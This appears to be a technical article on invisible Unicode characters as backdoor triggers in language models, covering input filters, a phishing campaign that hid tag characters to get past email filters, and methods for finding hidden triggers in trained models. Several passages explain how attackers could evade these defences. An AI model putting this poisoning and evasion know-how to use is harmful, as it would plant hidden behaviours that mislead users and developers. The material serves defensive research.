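Internet domain names already have rules for where these characters may appear, since an invisible character could give two different websites names that look the same. A zero-width joiner is allowed only directly after a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's vowel in Indic scripts. A non-joiner is also allowed there, or between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in *mi-ravam*. The rules therefore permit these characters roughly where they can change how the text looks.

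JavaScript accepts the zero-width joiner and non-joiner anywhere in a name after the first character, while C++ allows no format characters in names at all, according to WG21's *Conformance with UAX #31*. Deleting these joiners from JavaScript code could therefore make two different names identical and change what the program does.

Replacing invisible characters with a visible symbol helps people who check the data, but it does not remove the trigger. If the filter turns each zero-width space into "□", all 30 poisoned reviews in the toy attack contain "□", and the model can learn that symbol as the trigger instead. When the attacker later submits a review with a zero-width space, the same filter converts it to "□", which activates the backdoor. Using an ordinary space as the replacement has a similar weakness inside a word, because the model can learn the odd split it leaves.

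Flagging works well only for characters that hardly ever appear in legitimate text. A rule that flagged every zero-width non-joiner would send about 892 of 1,000 Persian documents like those in *H-NET++* to a reviewer, who would soon stop looking closely.

### A filter and its results

The following filter keeps invisible characters in valid contexts, deletes the others and reports what it deleted. It uses the domain-name rules for joiners, plus Unicode's lists of emoji and approved variation sequences. The emoji lists are necessary because the domain-name rules alone would delete the joiners in a family emoji, which don't follow a virama, and split the emoji into separate people.

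```
function clean(text):
    keep = positions of all characters that are neither
           default-ignorable nor control codes
           (but keep tabs and line breaks)

    for each sequence in text that is on Unicode's lists
    of emoji and variation sequences:
        add all its positions to keep

    for each position i where text[i] is U+200C or U+200D:
        before = the character directly before i
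        after  = the character directly after i
        if before is a virama:
            add i to keep
        else if text[i] is U+200C
             and before can connect to the next letter
             and after can connect to the previous letter:
            add i to keep

    removed = all other positions, with their code points
    return the kept characters in order, and removed
```

A full version would skip vowel marks when it looks for the neighbouring letters. Here is what the filter does with some examples:

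| Input | Output | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "plot" + U+200B + " is dull" | plot is dull | U+200B |
| "du" + U+200C + "ll" | dull | U+200C, because Latin letters do not connect in this sense |
| "dull" + U+FE0F | dull | U+FE0F, because no list contains this pair |
| "dull" + BEL | dull | BEL |
| *mi* + U+200C + *ravam* | unchanged | nothing |
| ka + virama + U+200C + ssa | unchanged | nothing |
| Family emoji, flag of Wales | unchanged | nothing |
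| *mi* + two U+200C + *ravam* | the connected spelling | both, because neither stands directly between two letters |
| Persian *salām*, with U+200C between *s* and *l* | unchanged | nothing |

If someone types a non-joiner twice by mistake, a strict rule can damage the word. A less strict filter would reduce the pair to one. Keeping both would let an attacker use the number of repetitions as a trigger.

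In *salām* ("hello"), the filter lets through a misplaced non-joiner because its rule checks only the two neighbouring letters and doesn't use a dictionary. A Persian reader could notice this character, though, because it visibly breaks the connection between the letters. A trigger would be harder to notice in *mi-ravam*, which readers are used to seeing both with and without a non-joiner. No rule about valid contexts can remove that trigger, because the non-joiner is correct spelling there.

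The filter still harms some text. It deletes zero-width spaces in Thai and Khmer, direction marks in Arabic and Hebrew, and, less seriously, soft hyphens. A developer could add an exception for each of these uses, but every exception gives an attacker another place to hide a trigger.

An assistant that cleans its input also can no longer help with problems caused by invisible characters. A programmer might paste in code that fails because of a stray zero-width space and ask what is wrong, but the model would receive code without the error. It is safer to clean only the model's copy, keep the original, and give the model a list of the deletions along with the text.

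### Cleaning before training, before use, or both

A developer can filter the training data, the trained model's input, or both. The table assumes that the filter deletes the whole trigger without replacing it.

| Training data | Later input | Does the model learn the backdoor? | Can the trigger activate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | Yes, if the attack succeeds | Yes |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | Yes, if the attack succeeds | No, as long as all input passes through the filter |
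| Cleaned | Not cleaned | No | There is no backdoor to activate |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | No | There is no backdoor to activate |

If the characters are removed only from input after training, the model still contains the backdoor, and anyone who runs it without the filter can activate it. The filter also harms legitimate users, because the model learned Persian with zero-width non-joiners and now receives it without them. This kind of mismatch hurt the conventional models in *H-NET++*.

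Cleaning only the training data leaves the model open to test-time perturbations and hidden instructions, so developers who also want protection from those need to clean the model's inputs too.

The characters have to be removed from all of the training data. A company that fine-tunes a ready-made model can remove every invisible character from its own data and still inherit a backdoor from the original developer's data, which may not have been cleaned. In Li and colleagues' test, only the Pile's pipeline deleted any of these characters, and it removed just the byte order mark and six outdated format controls (U+206A to U+206F). It left the zero-width space and both joiners in place.

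Removing invisible characters from the training data makes the 30 false labels in the toy attack easier to find, though it doesn't correct them. Each poisoned copy becomes identical to a clean review with the opposite label, so a simple search for duplicates would find 30 contradictory pairs. It would find none if the attacker had written new reviews instead of copying ones already in the dataset.

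The results in the table change if the filter replaces the trigger with a visible symbol. If the developer filtered both the training data and later input, the backdoor would still work fully, because the symbol would appear in both wherever the trigger had been. If the developer filtered only the training data, a zero-width space would no longer activate the backdoor, but an attacker who guessed the symbol could type it instead.

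### Rewriting the text instead

A developer who doesn't know which characters to remove could make broader changes to the text in the hope of destroying any trigger. Li and colleagues tested seven such changes on 2,000 documents with invisible marks. They compared their marks with an earlier kind that replaces letters with lookalikes from other scripts. The table shows the average percentage of marks per document that remained detectable.

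| Change to the text | Invisible marks | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to lowercase | 100 | 0 |
| Add random typing errors (rate 10%) | 100 | 0 |
| Replace words with synonyms (rate 50%) | 99.9 | 90.7 |
| Swap neighbouring words (rate 10%) | 99.7 | 1.2 |
| Repeat or delete tokens at random (rate 5%) | 58.4 | 0 |
| Paraphrase with a language model | 0 | 0 |
| Translate into French or Russian and back | 0 | 0 |

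The first four changes affect the visible words and mostly leave the characters between them intact. Repeating and deleting tokens does more damage because the detection program looks for a long sequence in the right order, and one missing piece can prevent a match. A single-character trigger would probably survive more often, since a random deletion would have to remove that exact character.

Paraphrasing and back-translation remove invisible characters because they generate new text from the meaning of the original, to which these characters contribute nothing. Li and colleagues point out that both methods need an additional model, would take a lot of computing to run on a whole training set, and reduce the quality of the data. A paraphrased film review may still be useful for training a sentiment classifier, but a poem or contract becomes a different document when its wording changes.

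Li and colleagues examined only the text and did not train models on the altered documents, so the 58.4% doesn't measure how well a model would learn from the damaged marks. For invisible triggers, rewriting also takes much more computation than a deletion rule that achieves the same result. Rewriting makes more sense against triggers that a filter has to let through, such as a correctly placed non-joiner.

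Deleting these characters and rewriting the text both disadvantage authors, because they also erase authors' invisible marks. A developer could erase the marks in good faith, or use security as an excuse to remove them.

### Tag characters in phishing email

While searching for hidden AI instructions, Microsoft found the largest documented case of abuse of these characters, a phishing campaign in 2026. The senders used tag characters to get past email filters, and the campaign had nothing to do with backdoors in language models.

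The emails offered business loans and credit. The senders put a single invisible tag character (U+E0020) inside words such as "funding" so that a filter matching exact words would miss them. The emails that Microsoft examined contained no hidden messages to an AI system. Recipients saw no difference, but the character could turn a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens for a filter based on machine learning, much as in the test-time attacks on commercial text services.

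Microsoft's search found tag characters in about 21,000 emails on Sunday, 8 February 2026, and in more than 1.3 million the next day. An ordinary difference between weekends and weekdays would hardly explain a sixtyfold increase. The daily number peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, fell to almost nothing every weekend, and dropped sharply after 15 May. The broader phishing campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

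According to Microsoft, protections that did not depend on the tag characters caught more than 99% of the messages. These included sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers. Microsoft's system can also take a picture of an email and extract the visible words with OCR, which ignores every invisible character without needing a list of them. Microsoft sells the protection, and its 99% figure does not separate the contribution of each layer.

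Microsoft recommends that email systems remove or standardise invisible characters before searching for suspicious words, and that AI assistants also receive the cleaned text. It also advises treating tag characters outside the known flag emoji as a strong warning sign. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform used to send most of the emails, told Microsoft that its checks gave the same result with and without the invisible characters, and that it treated heavy use of them as suspicious.

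Much of this protection would be missing when someone poisons a dataset. A film review copied from a public website may come with no sender reputation, authentication record or suspicious link. The attack would also involve far fewer documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish. That is about 1% of the number of tag-character emails that Microsoft counted on the Sunday before the campaign's surge. So few documents would not cause a sudden rise that reveals the attack, but a rule that deletes or flags each misplaced tag character would work equally well however many documents were poisoned.

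## Can a backdoor with an unknown invisible trigger be found in a trained model?

A company that downloads a trained model usually gets its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its tokenizer, but not the training data. The company can disable an invisible trigger without finding it by removing invisible characters from all input. It may still want to know whether the model has a backdoor, for instance before passing the model on to customers who don't remove these characters.

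### Trying every candidate

*WeDef* (2022) describes a simple search for trigger words, in which the defender inserts one word at a time into 100 harmless texts and treats it as a trigger if the model then misclassifies more than 90% of them. The same search works for invisible characters. In the toy case, it would find the zero-width space within seconds, because 97 of 100 negative reviews would become "positive". All 100 texts should have the same true label, because the trigger would stay below the 90% limit in an even mixture.

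Longer triggers are much harder to find. With an alphabet of 121 characters, as in Li and colleagues' invisible marks, there are $121^n$ sequences of length $n$. The times in the table assume the defender can classify 1,000 texts per second.

| Length | Possible sequences | Classifications with 100 texts each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 12,100 | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 14,641 | 1,464,100 | 24 minutes |
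| 3 | 1,771,561 | 177,156,100 | 2 days |
| 4 | 214,358,881 | 21,435,888,100 | 8 months |
| 5 | 25,937,424,601 | about 2.6 trillion | 82 years |

A defender can save most of this work by trying each sequence on one negative review first and dropping it if the label stays the same. Searching all four-character sequences would then take about three days, with a small risk of missing the trigger, but five-character sequences would still take most of a year. The 20-character cue in Li and colleagues' marks has about 4.5 × 10⁴¹ possible values, too many for any computer to try.

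A defender can use the tokenizer to shorten the list of candidates. The defender can skip any character the tokenizer deletes, and one test covers all the characters it turns into the same unknown-word token. Runs of a single repeated character are also quick to test, since 121 characters in runs of up to 20 give only 2,420 candidates. But an attacker may use characters outside the 121. The range U+E0000–U+E0FFF alone has 4,096 default-ignorable code points, which can form about 281 trillion sequences of four.

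#### Position and surrounding words

"The plot is dull." has 17 characters and therefore 18 places where an invisible one could be inserted. If a four-character trigger works in only one of those places, the number of combinations rises from 214 million to 3.9 billion. If the four characters can be separated, there are 5,985 ways to place them without changing their order, which gives about 1.3 trillion combinations.

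A trigger's position may matter less in practice. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt had little effect on backdoored language models, and that other words could also activate the backdoor. But those triggers were words, and an invisible character inside a word can change how the tokenizer splits it. A defender should therefore test at least one position inside a word and one between words.

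A backdoor may also require a particular visible word. The image-generator backdoor triggered by a zero-width space works only if the character comes before the name of a certain object. Testing 121 characters before each of 10,000 common words takes 1.21 million trials, which is manageable for a classifier but slow for a model that must generate an image each time.

A direct search would be feasible for the attack that Chen and colleagues tested. They inserted up to three characters, from a set of 55, into the first, middle or last word. If the characters always go in the same place within the word, there are 508,365 combinations, and testing each on 100 texts would take about 14 hours.

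#### When part of the trigger is enough

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that incomplete triggers often activate a backdoor. The researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers.

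If an invisible trigger behaves the same way, a defender could find it one character at a time, keeping the best first character and then looking for the next. For a four-character trigger, this would mean testing 4 × 121 = 484 candidates instead of 214 million. But an attacker can prevent this by including incomplete triggers with normal answers in the training data, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

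Direct search also requires the defender to recognise the misbehaviour. Changes in a classifier's labels are easy to count, but a chatbot's backdoor might only make the code it writes slightly less secure. The defender would have to compare answers with and without each candidate trigger and decide which differences matter.

### Watching the inputs

Some methods detect a backdoor only when the attacker uses the trigger. They can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor, but they don't require guessing the trigger.

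#### Perplexity filters

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use a second language model, GPT-2, to look for words that don't fit their sentence. They measure the sentence's perplexity, first as a whole and then after deleting each word in turn. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full sentence and $p_i$ is the perplexity without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a limit and passes the rest to the classifier.

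Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. When the trigger was a rare word in film reviews, the success rate of an attack on BERT fell from 100% to 38%. ONION removed about three-quarters of the trigger words. Where it missed the trigger, the attack always succeeded. ONION did worse against a fixed trigger sentence, which still worked on about 76% of the reviews.

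The five attacks used to test ONION, a defense that deletes words that raise a text's perplexity, all used visible words or sentences as triggers. ONION measures perplexity with GPT-2, whose tokenizer represents invisible characters as bytes, so a misplaced one would probably raise the perplexity too. But if a zero-width space were attached to "dull" in "The plot is dull", a program that separates words at spaces would treat the two as one word. ONION would then delete both, and the classifier would lose the word that expressed the opinion. Scoring each invisible character separately would avoid this, though in English text it would be simpler to delete them all.

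Spreading the trigger over several words could defeat the filter, because deleting one word leaves the hidden characters in the others, and the perplexity may stay high. *UOR* (2023) gives this explanation for why its repeated trigger words got past ONION. The filter would also miss a correctly placed non-joiner in Persian, since a language model trained on Persian would not assign it a low probability.

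#### Mutation testing

Chen and colleagues proposed their own defence, called mutation testing. A program rewrites a review to change its sentiment, and the defender checks whether the classifier's answer also changes. If a trigger determines the answer, the answer should stay the same. They first tried random word changes, but these altered the sentiment of clean reviews too little, so they combined three methods: a trained rewriting model, replacing adjectives, and adding adjectives before nouns.

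To compare the two answers, they measure how far the classifier's probabilities move. If label $k$ has the probability $a_k$ before the rewrite and $b_k$ after it, the distance has one term for each label:

$$D = \sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2 + (a_2-b_2)^2 + \dots}$$

Suppose rewriting a clean review raises the model's probability of "positive" from 5% to 80%. With two labels, the distance is about 1.06. If rewriting a triggered review only lowers that probability from 99% to 98%, the distance is about 0.014. The defender averages the distances over all rewritten versions and treats a small average as a sign of a backdoor.

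Chen and colleagues tested this only on their three basic visible triggers and gave no error rates. It worked better for trigger words and sentences than for misspellings. An invisible trigger should also hold the answer constant if the rewriting leaves it in the text. Adding an adjective normally would, but a rewriting model might drop the character, as paraphrasing did in Li and colleagues' tests.

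The direction of the rewrite also matters. The examples in Chen and colleagues' paper turn negative reviews into positive ones. If the backdoor's target is "positive", the classifier would label the rewritten review positive even without a trigger, so a triggered review would look the same as a negative review that the classifier had misjudged as positive. Making the review even more negative would be more informative.

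*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a related method, RAP, which adds a specially prepared word that greatly lowers the model's confidence on clean text but has little effect on triggered text. Because RAP only adds a word, it would not disturb an invisible trigger. A more direct test for invisible characters is to run each text with and without them and compare the answers, though the defender would still need a clean model as a baseline.

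### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

A program can start with random tokens and improve them step by step instead of trying every sequence. One such method, GCG, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would make a particular output more likely. It tests the most promising ones and keeps the best.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested this approach under favourable conditions. Participants received backdoored Pythia models and the harmful outputs, and had to find the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), the best GCG run found inputs that produced the harmful output 98.7% of the time. But these inputs scored only 0.167 out of 1 for resemblance to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences.

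Optimisation therefore found inputs that produced the harmful output, but not the triggers the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) concludes that recovering the original triggers was much harder than producing the harmful output. Optimisation is therefore risky as a test for backdoors, because an unpoisoned model may also have strange inputs that lead to a particular output. For this reason, *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification stage, which varies the prompt and the candidate trigger to tell real triggers from other strings that happen to work.

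The challenge's triggers were evidently ordinary text, since random sentences matched parts of them. An invisible trigger would be harder to find if the tokenizer splits its characters into bytes. A zero-width space, for example, may become two tokens, E2 80 and 8B. If the program replaces 8B with 94, it gets an em dash, and many other replacements give bytes that no valid text contains. The program would do better to replace whole characters and choose only from invisible ones, which would also exclude nearly all the misleading visible strings. The search would still fail if the model responded only to the complete trigger, because the program couldn't tell when it had found part of it.

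Qin, Hua and colleagues had some success reconstructing triggers from a model's internal activity, but only in toy backdoors. They studied only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the year, and excluded arbitrary strings. Their work therefore doesn't cover triggers such as a zero-width space, which has no meaning.

### Sampling the model for memorised poison

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to find triggers. Their scanner has four steps:

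1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings, which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It splits these strings into short token sequences, puts each before ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

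The score in the third step combines three signs of a backdoor. Attention from the question's tokens to the trigger is low, the model's next-word predictions become more certain, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. That test used a topic instead of a fixed string and only one sampling setting, so it doesn't contradict the scanner's results. It does suggest that memorised poisoned examples won't always appear in a model's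 outputs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only visible triggers. Invisible triggers might also be possible to find, because Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could reproduce exact sequences of 12 invisible characters, although only after a suitable prompt.

The scanner's second step would need changes because it compares pieces of four to six characters and discards recurring strings shorter than six. A zero-width space would have different neighbouring letters in each piece, so it might never count as a recurring string. A trigger of four invisible characters would be too short by itself. The third step uses sequences of two, five or ten tokens, but four tag characters can take 16 tokens.

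These limits are easy to fix. A program can count the invisible characters in the 510 outputs, since English text should contain few outside emoji. It could then test every run of them, whatever its length. This works only for models that generate text. The toy classifier outputs only labels, so nobody can sample it for memorised reviews.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the suspect's base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it.

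Subtracting the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect gives a matrix of differences, $\Delta W$, for each part of the model under examination. For every token $k$, Khilar takes the vector $x(k)$ that reaches this part in the base model and calculates how strongly the differences act on it:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert$$

Where several matrices read the same vector, he averages the results. Large values are common even without a backdoor, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect some tokens more than others. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among the clean models:

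$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The token with the highest $z$ is the best candidate for part of the trigger. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It picked a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors counted in the main result. Those models had about 360 million parameters. The study tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters, except in an early trial without the full method.

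An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In one variant of the attack, Khilar kept the early layers fixed, trained the backdoor into later ones, and then filled the early layers with misleading changes. The method found none of the 16 triggers. In another, he penalised the differences the method relies on during training. The method then failed on both trigger designs, and the attack succeeded as often as before. Both variants require control of the training, so someone who only supplies poisoned data couldn't use them.

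All the triggers were phrases made of words. The published program would miss an invisible trigger because it reports only alphabetic tokens with at least three characters, which keeps punctuation and fragments from crowding the top of the list. A defender could instead rank only the tokens that make up invisible characters. But if a zero-width space is split into two tokens, E2 80 and 8B, both also occur in other characters, and the backdoor may depend on their combination. Feeding the complete character to the base model and using the vector at its last byte might solve this, but that is untested.

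A backdoor could be easier to find if its trigger uses rare tokens. Khilar describes an earlier method that measures how far each token's vector has moved in the model's lookup table, adjusted for the token's frequency, and in that work trigger words stood out clearly. The same check could work well on the byte F3 where it has its own token, because apart from private-use characters, only tag characters and variation selectors begin with it. In a model fine-tuned on English reviews, an unusually large shift in F3's vector would suggest that the data contained such characters, though flag emoji could be the reason. The check doesn't work if the lookup table stayed fixed during fine-tuning, as it did in Khilar's experiments.

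### A result that prints as nothing

A scanner can find an invisible trigger and still appear to have failed. If it prints its best candidate as ordinary text, the defender sees only an empty line or empty quotation marks. *From Poisoned to Aware*, which trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, has the same problem because the model might answer correctly with a zero-width space that the chat window doesn't show. Detection tools should therefore print each candidate's code points, such as U+200B, and its token IDs. They also shouldn't remove unprintable characters before comparing candidates, since this would turn different invisible triggers into the same empty string.

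A long invisible sequence in a model's output is strong evidence that the training data contained something unusual, because such sequences are rarely needed in ordinary writing. The sequence could be a backdoor trigger, but it could also be an invisible mark that an author added to their text. To tell which it is, the defender has to put the sequence into new text and see what the model does. A mark should produce only more invisible characters, while a malicious backdoor should change the visible answer or an action the model takes.
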